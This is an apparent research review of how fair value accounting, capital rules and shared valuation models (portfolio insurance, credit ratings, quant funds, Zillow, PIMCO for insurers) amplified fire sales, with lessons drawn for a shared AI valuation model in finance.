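Suppose an insurer bought a mortgage bond for $100 that now trades at $50 but would bring in only $45 in a quick sale. Suppose also that the capital charge is 10 percent of the bond's recorded value, and that the insurer needs capital equal to twice the charge. If the insurer has already marked the bond down to $50, selling it reduces its capital by $5 but reduces the capital it needs by $10, so an insurer short of capital is $5 closer to meeting its need even though it sold at a bad price. If the bond is still recorded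 at $100, selling it reduces the insurer's capital by $55 and the capital it needs by only $20, so the insurer keeps it. Selling $50 of top-rated bonds at full price would reduce the capital needed by just 40 cents, which is why insurers would not simply sell their most liquid assets.

Merrill and colleagues tested this on 14,172 pairs of trades by 1,014 insurers between 2006 and 2012. Each pair was two successive trades in the same bond, so the bond's fixed features couldn't explain the change in price. The researchers also allowed for changes in mortgage defaults and local house prices. But an insurer might be short of capital because it had bought bad bonds, which would sell cheaply anyway, so they looked at insurers that were short of capital because their insurance business had lost cash, usually through higher claims.

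Among property and casualty insurers with such losses, a one-standard-deviation larger loss was associated with an additional 11.6 percent drop in price when they sold. Life insurers showed no such effect through the end of 2008. In the first nine months of 2009, when they expected to come under the same accounting rules, their additional discount was as large as 13.5 percent. Both types of insurer sold at the largest discounts on bonds with the highest mortgage default rates, which carried the highest capital charges.

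The change in the life insurers' behaviour is hard to explain without the accounting rules, since bad management, for example, would have shown up in 2008 as well. Early 2009 was an unusually bad time to sell, but life insurers with healthy cash flows did not sell at similar discounts. The evidence about the whole market is less clear, because insurers were only some of the sellers and fewer than a third of the paired trades involved insurers with cash losses. Prices did rebound after the crisis, and the insurers that had traded these bonds most had stopped buying, both of which would be expected if fire sales were widespread.

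Historical cost accounting could also depress the prices of bonds unrelated to housing. Merrill and colleagues cite work showing that life insurers using it tended to keep their downgraded mortgage bonds and sell corporate bonds that had risen in value.

### When banks' marks counted as capital

Khan's 2010 paper studies how trouble spreads between banks, using monthly share prices of 793 American bank holding companies from 1988 to 2007. Khan counts a month as extremely bad for a bank if its share return was in the lowest tenth of its own history. When the shares of the 17 biggest lenders were doing badly, an average of 21 percent of banks had an extremely bad month, compared with 6 percent at other times. The figure was 24 percent when banks also reported an above-median share of their assets and liabilities at fair value, and 31 percent when markets were illiquid as well. After allowing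 for market returns, interest rates and differences between years, Khan found a link between fair value reporting and the spread of trouble only in illiquid markets.

Khan argues that fair value reporting did more than give investors better information about banks that really were in trouble. If it had done only that, it should also have made bank shares rise together in good times, and it did not. Laux and Leuz offer another explanation, the spread of margin requirements and of securities that depended on credit ratings over the same years. The data also end before the worst of the crisis, and they show that share prices fell together, but not that banks sold assets.

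The published version of the paper, Khan (2019), uses a better test. In 1993, a new accounting rule, SFAS 115, made banks record available-for-sale securities at fair value in their equity. Regulatory capital closely followed equity at the time, so swings in fair value began to affect it, and risk to the banking system rose. Regulators later excluded these swings from capital without changing the accounting, and the risk fell again. The harm came from counting the swings in regulatory capital, and Khan found no sign that the fair value information itself did any.

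### Why the studies disagree

Side by side, the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest:

| Who held the assets | Did lower marks reduce regulatory capital? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, after the 1993 rule | Yes | Risk to the banking system rose |
| Banks, after regulators excluded the marks | No | The risk fell |
| Banks outside their trading books, 2007–2008 | Rarely | No general rise in sales of securities |
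| Property and casualty insurers, 2007–2009 | Yes, for bonds that had fallen far | Firms short of capital sold at a discount |
| Life insurers, 2007–2008 | Rarely | No extra discount |
| Life insurers, early 2009 | They expected so | Firms short of capital sold at a discount |

Fair value marks were associated with forced sales or contagion when they counted towards capital and the owner had little capital to spare. Laux and Leuz suspected something like this. They warned that fair value accounting may have done little harm because it had little effect on banks' capital, and that their findings did not justify using it more widely. In *Were there fire sales in the RMBS market?*, the published version of the insurance study, Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues (2021) also blame the combination of capital rules and fair value marks.

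Most bank loans stayed at historical cost, so the largest item on a commercial bank's balance sheet could not start the loop of fair value write-downs and forced sales. Mortgage securities, the assets at the centre of the crisis, could start it, but banks mostly valued them with models instead of copying panic prices into their books. Late in 2008, JPMorgan classified most of its mortgage securities as Level 3, the category for valuations that rely on significant unobservable inputs.

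For investment banks and hedge funds, short-term borrowing mattered more than regulatory capital, and a change in accounting rules would not have stopped their lenders' margin calls.

### What carries over to AI valuations

The effects of a shared AI valuation model would be limited in the same way as those of fair value marks in 2008. Its errors would do the most harm where marks count towards capital or support borrowing. Khan notes that rules adopted after the crisis again count gains and losses on the largest American banks' available-for-sale securities as regulatory capital. This makes those banks more exposed to such errors than they were in 2008.

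The 2008 crisis is a weaker comparison for how marks would behave. Each bank then had its own models and reasons to delay reporting losses. If Lehman's marks did reflect only 30 percent of the fall in prices, that would have slowed the loop considerably. In the earlier example with a leverage of 10, marks that moved by 30 percent of each price fall would cut the multiplier from 1.82 to 1.16. Firms that used one AI model and updated it every day would lose much of this protection. A manager could still overrule the model, but would have to explain to an auditor why the firm's figure was higher than everyone else's.

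The delay in write-downs in 2008 also did harm, since investors stopped believing the banks' figures. In the share price studies, investors discounted Level 3 assets less at banks that used outside valuers or one of the four biggest audit firms. A shared AI model would also be an outside valuer and could reassure investors in the same way. Laux and Leuz argue that prompt write-downs also discourage reckless lending before a crisis, because lenders know they can't hide the losses. A shared model would have this effect only if its valuations reflected the losses in time. If they were late, its users would all write down their assets together, whereas in 2008 banks did so at different times and by different amounts.

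## What happened when the accounting rules were relaxed in 2008 and 2009

Between September 2008 and April 2009, American and international rule-makers gave firms several new ways to keep low market prices out of their accounts. Politicians and accounting boards acted long before researchers had worked out how much harm fair-value accounting had done. These changes are the nearest precedent for regulators letting firms disregard a shared AI model's valuations in an emergency.

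### The American guidance of autumn 2008

On 30 September 2008, accountants at the SEC and staff of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, jointly answered banks' most urgent questions. The SEC (2008) explained that if a security had no active market, a firm could value it from its own forecast of the security's payments, as long as it allowed for the risk premium that buyers would demand. The firm had to consider brokers' quotes and distressed sales as evidence, but neither determined the value.

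Three days later, Congress passed the bank rescue act, which lets the SEC suspend Statement 157, the American standard on measuring fair value, for any company or type of transaction if this serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors. The SEC never used this power, and a study the act required advised against using it. Laux and Leuz point out that firms would still have had to use fair value during a suspension because other standards also refer to it, but without the rules on how to measure it.

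On 10 October, the FASB turned the staff's answers into formal guidance with a worked example, which its chairman later submitted to Congress (Herz (2009), in *Testimony of Robert H. Herz*). In the example, a firm owns a security built from risky home loans. When the security last traded actively, buyers earned 15 percent a year on it. The firm adds one percentage point for higher default risk and four for the difficulty of selling, to reach 20 percent. Two brokers' models imply 23 and 27 percent. The firm settles on 22 percent, giving its own estimate more weight because the brokers' figures are not binding offers.

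Suppose the security promises a single payment of $100 in five years. It is worth about $50 at a discount rate of 15 percent, $37 at 22 percent and $30 at the more pessimistic broker's 27 percent. The guidance therefore allowed a value more than a fifth above the lowest quote, but the firm still had to record most of the fall. Adding only the one percentage point for default risk, and nothing for the difficulty of selling, would have given a value of about $48.

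### A way out of fair value for European banks

American rules already let banks move securities out of the trading category in rare circumstances, but international rules did not. European leaders and finance ministers, notably the French president Nicolas Sarkozy, complained that this put European banks at a disadvantage. Under this pressure, the IASB allowed such transfers on 13 October 2008 without its usual consultation, and the European Commission (2008) wrote the change into EU law two days later.

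The IASB (2008) began allowing banks to move securities out of the trading category in rare circumstances, and gave that summer's market turmoil as a possible example. A bank could stop measuring a suitable asset at fair value if it intended and was able to hold the asset for the foreseeable future. The bank then recorded the asset at cost, using its fair value on the date of the move as the cost.

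According to IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008), a bank that reclassified before 1 November could backdate the move to 1 July. Suppose a bond was worth 90 on 1 July and 70 in late October. The bank could decide in late October, already knowing the size of the loss, to move the bond at 90. The loss of 20 would then not appear in its profit or equity unless it later concluded that the borrowers would not pay.

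### The American changes of April 2009

American banks and credit unions lobbied Congress hard to relax the rules further, according to American Banker's *Congress To Quit Meddling In Accounting Rules*. At a hearing on 12 March 2009, Congressman Paul Kanjorski warned that Congress would legislate if the rule-makers did not act (*Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski*, 2009). Lawmakers gave Herz three weeks to produce new guidance (Insurance Journal, *Congress Gives U.S. Official 3 Weeks to Revise Mark-to-Market Accounting*, 2009).

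Kanjorski cited the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta, which had to record a loss of $87.3 million on three mortgage securities when it expected to lose $44,000 on them, starting in about 15 years. Herz accepted that some complaints were valid, but he told Congress that critics had often visited him a few weeks before becoming insolvent, CFO reported.

The FASB made three changes on 9 April 2009, after receiving more than 600 comment letters. The one on inactive markets, *Determining Fair Value When the Volume and Level of Activity* (2009), lists eight signs that trading has fallen sharply, including few recent deals and a wide gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. When a firm finds that a sale was not orderly, for example because the seller was close to bankruptcy, it must give the price little or no weight. But the firm may not assume that every sale in a thin market was forced. All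 five board members voted for this guidance.

The change to impairments passed by three votes to two, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Previously, a firm had to deduct the entire fall in a bond's price from profit unless it declared that it could and would hold the bond until the price recovered. Under FASB's *Recognition and Presentation of Other-Than-Temporary Impairments* (2009), a firm that does not intend to sell the bond, and probably won't have to, deducts only the credit loss, which is the part of the fall that reflects payments it no longer expects to receive. The rest goes to a separate line in equity. Under this rule, the Atlanta bank would have deducted at most about $44,000 of its loss from profit.

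The FASB noted that this had little or no effect on tangible common equity, a measure of capital that investors watch, because the bond's value on the balance sheet stayed the same. It had a larger effect on regulatory capital, because losses on available-for-sale bonds generally reduced that capital only if they were counted in profit.

The third change gave investors more information by requiring firms to disclose every quarter, instead of once a year, the fair values of financial assets that they held at cost (FASB (2009)).

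### How much capital reclassification saved

Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2023), in *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, studied 302 listed banks in 39 countries that used international rules. In their 2008 accounts, 124 of the banks reclassified assets, and 82 of those gained regulatory capital by doing so. The researchers compared the gain with the other ways in which the banks raised their capital:

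| Source of capital | Banks, 2008 | € billion, 2008 | € billion, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government support | 53 | 107.8 | 119.2 |
| Smaller provisions for bad loans | 148 | 35.8 | 54.5 |
| Selling shares to investors | 92 | 29.7 | 24.3 |
| Counting future tax savings | 102 | 23.7 | 14.6 |
| Reclassifying assets | 82 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Gains on assets sold | 62 | 3.6 | 19.1 |

Reclassification accounted for about 9 percent of the total in 2008 and almost nothing in 2009, when banks could no longer backdate. Among banks that had a saving, the average was 0.27 percent of risk-weighted assets. If a bank aims for capital of 8 percent of those assets, a saving of that size supports about 3.4 percent of them, so the option let the average bank with a saving avoid selling roughly that share. The median saving was a third as large.

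The biggest firms used the option most. IAS Plus' *CESR's report on reclassification of financial instruments* (2009) summarises a study by European securities regulators of 100 large financial companies. The study found that 61 percent reclassified financial instruments, and that their reported results for 2008 would otherwise have been €28 billion lower. Mazars' *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* reports that 11 of 12 European banks moved about €300 billion of assets and avoided €13.5 billion of losses.

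These savings could turn a loss into a profit. Researchers examined the 2008 accounts of 219 European banks and found that about a third had used the option extensively. Reclassification raised those banks' average return on equity from −1.4 to 1.3 percent. The assets they moved averaged 3.9 percent of total assets but 131 percent of equity, so under fair-value accounting, each further 10 percent fall in the value of those assets would have reduced equity by about 13 percent.

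In the sample of 302 banks, those with an above-median capital surplus were about 20 percentage points less likely to reclassify assets than those with smaller surpluses. Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske also looked at countries where regulators left losses on available-for-sale assets out of capital, so reclassifying these assets did not save any capital. Banks there were 17 to 26 percentage points less likely to reclassify them. This suggests that managers reclassified partly to protect regulatory capital, not only to make their accounts look better.

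### Commerzbank and the cost of insulation

The option to reclassify assets had lasting effects at some banks. The CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals, calculated that reclassification let Commerzbank, a large German bank, avoid recognising losses of about 17 percent of its equity in 2011 alone. For a bank with a leverage of 20, recognising such a loss would raise leverage to about 24, and the bank would have to sell 16 percent of its assets to return to 20. Sales on that scale could have pushed prices down for everyone else. But anyone who relied on the bank's reported equity was using a figure that left out these losses.

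Without the relaxed rules, two Greek banks, Alpha Bank and National Bank of Greece, would have had to write down their reclassified assets by 62 and 52 percent, respectively. These gaps were so large that the recorded values were almost useless as a guide to what the assets would sell for.

Investors did not treat the relief as good news. Shares of banks that went on to gain capital from the option fell by about 0.9 percent relative to their national markets when the IASB announced it, and by about as much again when the banks said they would use it. Both estimates are statistically weak. Announcements of government support, by contrast, raised bank shares by up to 4.9 percent. Over the following year, the gap between buying and selling prices widened for shares of reclassifying banks that did not fully disclose what they had done, a sign that investors were less sure what those banks were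 worth. Incomplete disclosure was common. In the securities regulators' study, 40 percent of companies failed to disclose a required figure for the gain or loss on the assets they moved.

In later years, the banks that had reclassified assets had less capital in stress tests, worse credit ratings and slower share price recoveries, especially if they had received no government support. Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske do not claim that reclassification caused this, and weak banks had been more likely to reclassify in the first place. But reclassification brought in no cash and no new shareholders, so a bank that relied on it alone still had its original problem.

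Excluding fair value losses from regulatory capital may also have delayed banks' efforts to repair their finances. In *What the financial crisis teaches us about bank disclosure and loss recognition* (SAFE Finance Blog, 2022), Bischof, Laux and Leuz report that banks with fair value losses were less inclined to cut dividends, raise equity or sell deteriorating assets in countries that excluded those losses. The exclusion is meant to prevent forced sales, but it also seems to have weakened the pressure to act early. They add that IKB and Northern Rock, two of the first European banks to get into trouble, held nearly all their assets at cost.

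### Selling the winners

The gains trading described earlier can also shift selling from one market to another. Suppose an insurer holds two bonds at their original cost of $100 each, a mortgage bond now worth $50 and a corporate bond now worth $110. Selling the mortgage bond would reduce its capital by $50, while selling the corporate bond would add $10. An insurer that needs capital will therefore sell the corporate bond and keep the mortgage bond. Under fair value accounting, its capital would already reflect both price changes, so selling either bond at its current price would have no further effect.

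Ellul, Jotikasthira, Lundblad and Wang (2015), cited by Bischof, Laux and Leuz, found this behaviour among insurers that used historical cost, while fair value accounting led some insurers to deal with their problems earlier.

Some of the 302 banks in the reclassification study may have done something similar. The sample's total gains from selling assets rose from €3.6 billion in 2008 to €19.1 billion in 2009, just as the benefit of reclassification disappeared. Part of that rise probably came from the market recovery, which gave banks more gains to take.

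### Bonds at cost before the 2023 bank failures

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, kept losses on its bonds out of its capital without any emergency relief. At the end of 2022, it classified about $91 billion of bonds as held-to-maturity. Interest rates had risen sharply since it bought them, so the bonds would have sold for about $76 billion. The $15 billion gap was nearly as large as the bank's equity of about $16 billion. Most of the bonds had government backing, so few people doubted that they would pay in full, and an impairment test based on missed payments would not have detected the loss.

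The bank disclosed the bonds' fair value in the notes to its accounts, but neither its reported equity nor its regulatory capital reflected the fall in their value. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors, most of whom had more in their accounts than the FDIC insured, tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

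If the bank's capital figures had used fair value, it might have had to raise money in 2022, while investors were still calm. Those figures might also have frightened depositors sooner. Either way, cost accounting worked only while depositors kept their money in the bank. Once they began to withdraw it, only the market value of the bonds mattered.

### What the relief bought

The clearest benefit of relaxing the rules was that a bank whose assets had lost value only because buyers were short of cash could wait for prices to recover, and many prices did after 2009. The evidence that it prevented forced sales is weaker. The best evidence comes from the life insurers described earlier, which held most of their mortgage bonds at cost in 2008 and did not sell at the extra discounts that other insurers short of capital accepted. The effects of the American changes of April 2009 are harder to judge,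 because the government was testing the big banks and pressing them to raise capital in the same months.

Relaxing the rules helped most when low prices were temporary and did the most harm when they lasted, as in Greece. Nobody could reliably tell at the time which low prices were temporary. But rule-makers could have reduced the harm by limiting the relief to banks that fully disclosed their losses and had a plan to raise capital.

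### Suspending an AI model's marks

A regulator would have the same difficulty if a shared AI model's valuations suddenly fell. If a corrupted data feed caused the fall, suspending the model's marks would stop a false alarm without losing any information. But if the model had started valuing software loans much lower, its marks might be wrong or might reflect losses that no one else had recognized yet, and suspending them could hide those losses.

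Firms would also need another way to value their assets. The American guidance of 2008 worked because banks had their own models and staff who could defend a rate of 22 percent against a broker's 27. A firm that had outsourced its valuations to an AI provider for years might have neither. It could keep its last valuation or turn to another provider, whose errors would probably be similar.

Old marks are dangerous in a fund that lets investors withdraw. Suppose a fund reports assets of 100 that are really worth 90, and investors who own a fifth of it withdraw 20 at the old mark. That leaves 70 for the remaining investors, whose loss rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. A suspension would therefore have to limit withdrawals too, or it would give investors a reason to rush to withdraw.

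The impairment change of April 2009 suggests a better approach, which is to keep publishing the lower value but limit its automatic consequences. A regulator could let firms report the AI marks but wait several months before counting them towards capital. Applying this to every firm at once would avoid the stigma of the IASB's voluntary option, and forbidding backdating would stop managers from choosing their relief with hindsight. The delay would not stop lenders from making margin calls or depositors from leaving, since both can act on the published marks.

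## Earlier cases of many firms relying on one model

In 2008, most banks valued their mortgage bonds with their own models. In other episodes, many firms took their valuations or trading instructions from one source, or from several sources that gave nearly the same answer. Five of these episodes are documented well enough to compare. They are not a fair sample, because shared models that worked without trouble for decades attracted few investigations.

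### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In the 1980s, American pension funds bought portfolio insurance, a strategy sold with the promise that it would limit losses when share prices fell without giving up gains when they rose. No one guaranteed to cover the losses if it failed. A computer model calculated how much to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The vendor adjusted the mix, usually by trading stock index futures, contracts whose price follows a share index. This meant buying after prices rose and selling after they fell.

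The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, roughly 2 percent of the American market. A typical model called for selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall. A firm with a leverage of 3 would sell about as much after the same fall to return to its target leverage. The pension funds using portfolio insurance therefore traded like leveraged investors, although they had not borrowed to buy their shares.

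The task force thought portfolio insurance had also contributed to the boom. Assets under the strategy more than quadrupled during 1987, and pension funds that adopted it typically put more money into shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

Share prices fell by about 10 percent between 14 and 16 October 1987, after bad trade figures and a bill to end tax breaks for takeovers. By Friday evening, portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion under their models but had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares. Other traders expected further sales by the insurers and sold first. On Monday, 19 October, portfolio insurers sold nearly $6 billion of shares and futures, about 15 percent of the trading in New York and on the main futures exchange in Chicago. The Dow Jones share index fell 22.6 percent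 that day.

Regulators disagreed about how much to blame the formulas for the crash, according to a Federal Reserve history (Carlson 2007). The SEC thought that formula selling had discouraged buyers, who could not tell how much more was coming. The Chicago exchange called it one of many sources of selling. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), doubted that formula selling and arbitrage had driven prices down in a spiral, and thought they explained at most a brief realignment between futures and share prices.

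The amounts partly support the doubters. From Wednesday to Monday, the insurers sold about $10 billion, or 0.3 percent of the market's value, while prices fell 31 percent. If those sales alone had caused the fall, the price impact m would have been about 100, compared with 0.05 in the earlier example. Other sellers and absent buyers must explain most of the fall, although some of them were reacting to sales that the formulas still required. The users' common error was about their ability to sell, not about what shares were worth. Each assumed it could sell at close to the last price, which was true for any one of them but not for all of them together.

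### Credit ratings and mortgage bonds

Many buyers of mortgage bonds before 2008 relied on a letter grade from one of three big rating agencies instead of estimating the losses themselves. Insurance regulators used the same grades to set the capital charges described earlier, as Becker, Opp and Saidi explain in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (2020).

Mortgage bonds come in ranked slices, and losses on the pool of loans reach the top slice last. The top slice therefore loses money only if a great many borrowers default together, so its value depends heavily on default correlation, which measures how closely the borrowers' fortunes are linked. A widely used model, the Gaussian copula, treats each borrower's fortunes as a weighted sum of one factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and one that is the borrower's own. A loan defaults if the sum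 falls below a threshold. In a large pool, the chance that more than a share x of the loans default is

Φ([Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − c) × Φ⁻¹(x)] / √c),

where p is each loan's chance of default, c is the default correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the top slice loses money only if more than 20 percent of the loans default. Its chance of a loss is then:

| Each loan's chance of default | c = 0.05 | c = 0.20 |
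|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 12% |

Raising only the default correlation from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a loss about 200 times as likely, and doubling the default rate as well makes it about 1,000 times as likely. Analysts had underestimated both the correlation and the default rate because they used data from decades in which American house prices had not fallen nationwide. The three rating agencies had made similar assumptions, so getting a second rating did not help much.

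The rating agencies corrected the error in many ratings at once. Standard & Poor's downgraded more than 30 percent of structured securities (bonds built from pools of loans) in 2008, half in 2009 and more than 30 percent in 2010. It upgraded almost none. If the errors had been unrelated, there would have been upgrades too.

Generous ratings had let insurers hold the bonds with less capital during the boom, and insurers raised their share of fixed-income investments from 12.3 percent in 2005 to 14.7 percent in 2008. The downgrades then increased the capital they needed. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Life Insurance Firms Seek Relief as Slumping Non-Agency MBS Push Capital Requirements* (2009) reports the industry's complaint that its requirements had jumped fivefold in six months to $11 billion. The property and casualty insurers described earlier sold mortgage bonds at a discount under this pressure.

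### Quantitative share funds in August 2007

Some hedge funds use models to pick shares that look cheap and shares that look expensive. They buy the first group and sell the second short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the two sides are equal in size, a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on the fund. The gains are small, so the funds enlarge them with leverage.

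In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds reported record losses, ranging from 5 to more than 30 percent according to *CFO*. Share prices as a whole had been fairly calm. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, propose that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to close its positions quickly, probably to raise cash or reduce its leverage after losses in another market.

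Suppose a fund has $100 of capital, owns $400 of cheap shares and is short $400 of expensive ones. A second fund with similar positions has to close them, so it sells the cheap shares and buys back the expensive ones, which pushes the cheap shares down 2 percent and the expensive ones up 2 percent. The first fund loses $8 on each side and has $84 left. To get back to $4 of each position per dollar of capital, it has to sell $56 of its cheap shares and buy back $72 of the expensive ones, which moves prices further and causes losses at the next fund with similar positions.

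Funds of this kind do not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo simulated five portfolios of large and medium-sized American companies as stand-ins. For three, they chose shares that were cheap relative to book value, earnings or cash flow. For the other two, they chose companies whose share prices or earnings had been rising. The three value portfolios lost money steadily through July, as they would if somebody were slowly closing similar positions.

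Khandani and Lo also used records of 805 million trades to simulate a simple market-maker, a trader who buys whatever has just fallen and sells whatever has just risen. This strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost money during it. They conclude that real market-makers cut back from 8 August, when the funds most needed somebody to trade with.

The funds' strategies rebounded strongly on 10 August, which suggests that their valuations had not been badly wrong. The funds were vulnerable because they all owned the same shares with borrowed money, so when one was forced to sell, the others lost money too.

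Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they suspected that even those directly involved had not seen the whole picture. Their stand-ins still reproduced the pattern using only measures from published academic research. This is relevant to AI because it means the funds could have arrived at similar positions without buying a model from the same supplier.

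### House estimates and the prices they learn from

A model's estimate of a house's value can influence the sale price, which then becomes data for the model's next estimates. Inman's *What's The Deal With Zillow Changing Its Zestimates?* (2018) describes a house in Carmichael, California, whose sellers asked for $380,000 and which Zillow valued at $380,414. When the sellers agreed to a price of $335,000, Zillow's estimate immediately dropped to $346,364.

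Suppose a house would sell for V if nobody had seen an estimate, and the estimate is too high by e. If buyers and sellers give the estimate a weight of w, the house sells for

V + we.

A model that learns only from such sales will be wrong by w × e in the next round, then by w² × e, and so on. If w is below 1, a single mistake fades, but a new mistake of size e in the same direction every round brings the total error toward e/(1 − w). The weight w has the same role as the loop gain in a fire sale.

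Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured how Zillow's estimates affected asking and sale prices in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. A nicer house has both a higher estimate and a higher price, whether or not the estimate affects the price. The researchers therefore used three changes to Zillow's algorithm in 2019, which altered the estimates for most houses although the houses had not changed. A 1 percent higher estimate raised the asking price by 0.733 percent and, for a given asking price, raised the sale price by 0.081 percent.

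If sale prices follow asking prices one for one, these figures imply that w is about 0.8. A single 1 percent error would then shrink to 0.33 percent after five rounds of sales. Fu and colleagues found in simulations that errors died out, partly because Zillow averages the prices of several similar houses, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. They also compared neighbourhoods where prices had jumped or dropped unusually when the pandemic emergency began in March 2020, and found that the gaps closed within a few months.

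This is good evidence about local errors but weaker evidence about errors that affect every neighbourhood. Averaging cannot cancel a mistake that all the comparable houses share, and comparing neighbourhoods would not reveal it. A steady bias could also accumulate even though a single shock fades. With w at 0.8, a model that was 1 percent too optimistic in every round would end up about 5 percent too high. That is an upper limit, because Zillow also uses tax records and other data, but extrapolating from recent price rises would produce this kind of steady optimism in a boom.

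The loop also makes a model look more accurate than it is. Zillow measures its error as the gap between the estimate and the sale price, which in the example is (1 − w)e. With w at 0.8, an estimate 10 percent too high would appear to be only about 2 percent too high. The measured error shrinks as people trust the estimate more. Fu and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Malik (2020) in which such a loop becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

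Yu (2020), who studied 120,482 sales around Philadelphia, also found that sale prices respond to changes in the online estimate, so buyers and sellers do use it. Such estimates have benefits too. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes*, a study of 4,027 properties in Pittsburgh calculated that the Zestimate raised sellers' profits by 4.36 percent on average and buyers' gains by 5.94 percent, because sellers were less likely to sell too cheaply and buyers found houses that suited them better. The journal article on the study, *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, notes that the estimates are less accurate in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones, so larger errors would enter the feedback loop there.

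Zillow itself lost a lot of money by trading on its forecasts. In 2018, it began buying houses to resell within months, and in early 2021 it started using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for some of them. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought nearly 10,000 houses and sold about 3,000. In November, it announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the houses it owned by $304 million because it had paid more than it expected to get for them. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

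Zillow's purchases were less than 1 percent of American house sales that quarter, too few to move national prices, and rivals such as Opendoor kept buying. Zillow also discovered the error within months, because it had to resell the houses. A mortgage lender relying on the same optimistic estimate might not find out for years, because the borrower would keep paying until a job loss or a fall in house prices exposed the shortfall. By then, other lenders could have made thousands of loans on estimates raised by the earlier sales. This is the most plausible way for a shared valuation model to amplify a boom, although nobody has yet shown it happening on a national scale.

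### One modeller for insurers' mortgage bonds

By late 2009, so many mortgage bonds had lost their high ratings that the old rules would have required insurers to hold four times as much capital against them as in 2008. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the American states' insurance regulators, stopped using ratings for these bonds. It hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate the expected loss on each bond backed by home loans, and a year later it hired another asset manager, BlackRock, to do the same for bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Every insurer that owned a given bond had to use the same estimate.

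As Becker and colleagues explain, the capital requirement became roughly the expected loss minus what the insurer had already written off. If PIMCO expected a loss of 12 percent and the insurer recorded the bond at 90 percent of face value, the requirement was about 2 percent. If the insurer recorded it at 88 percent or less, the requirement was close to zero.

This arrangement largely removed the incentive to sell after a markdown. Suppose the expected loss is 43 percent and the insurer marks the bond down from 70 to 60. It loses 10 in capital, but its capital requirement also falls by about 10, from 13 to 3.

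The change reduced insurers' capital requirements by more than $18 billion in 2010. Insurers became much less likely to sell mortgage bonds after a downgrade, but not other downgraded bonds. To check that capital was the reason, the researchers compared bonds on either side of the lines between the regulators' six bands. For a life insurer, the charge jumped from 1.3 to 4.6 percent when the uncovered loss passed 2.95 percent of the recorded value. Bonds just above and just below such a line are almost equally risky, yet life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell those just above. The published version of *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* adds that financially constrained insurers had a stronger tendency to keep downgraded mortgage bonds.

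Insurers took more risk under the new capital requirement. Bonds rated below investment grade grew from 22 percent of insurers' mortgage bonds in 2009 to 34 percent in 2015, but stayed at about 5 percent of their other bonds. Insurers also crowded out other buyers of new mortgage bonds, especially risky ones. Capital is supposed to absorb unexpected losses, but the new requirement covered only the losses that PIMCO and BlackRock expected. Becker and colleagues point out that preventing a fire sale required relief only for old bonds, not for new purchases.

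Most of the capital relief came from the formula, not from a more optimistic forecast. The estimates implied an average value of 86 cents on the dollar, compared with a market price of 81 cents. An insurer that recorded the average bond at its market price had therefore already written off 19 cents, more than the expected loss of 14 cents, and needed almost no capital for it. If it had recorded the bond at face value, it would have needed about 14 cents of capital under the same estimate.

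The arrangement also left regulators with few ways to notice a mistake. If PIMCO had underestimated every loss by five percentage points, all the insurers would have reported the same understated losses. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the financial system, warns that supervisors who use the same AI models as banks may take the resulting agreement as evidence that the results are correct. House prices recovered in the following years, so a second crash never tested the loss estimates.

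The NAIC now plans to model collateralised loan obligations, which are bonds backed by pools of company loans. Insurance Business' *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights* reports that the NAIC has postponed the start again, to 31 December 2026.

### Shared valuations, shared rules and leverage

| Case | What firms had in common | What made them trade | Leverage |
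|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | A trading formula | The formula itself | Not needed |
| Credit ratings, to 2009 | Valuations and capital rules | Higher capital charges | Mattered through capital rules |
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Similar positions | Losses and risk limits | High |
| House estimates | Valuations | Buyers' and sellers' own choices | Mortgages |
| Insurers, from 2009 | Valuations and capital rules | Little pressure to sell | Mattered through capital rules |

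The two fastest collapses, in 1987 and 2007, involved little or no shared error about what the assets were worth. Rules for cutting risk caused much of the decline both times, and prices recovered part of their losses within days. In Kohli's simulation of AI advisers, too, the market-wide losses came from shared selling rules rather than shared models. In the worst periods, those losses grew roughly with the square root of the share of the market that the advisers managed.

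Mortgage bonds offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because insurers had a shared valuation both before and after 2009. Insurers short of capital sold when a lower valuation raised their capital requirement, but they kept similar bonds, even after downgrades, when the capital formula offset most of a markdown. The comparison is imperfect because the market was recovering at the same time, but insurers continued to sell other downgraded bonds during that recovery.

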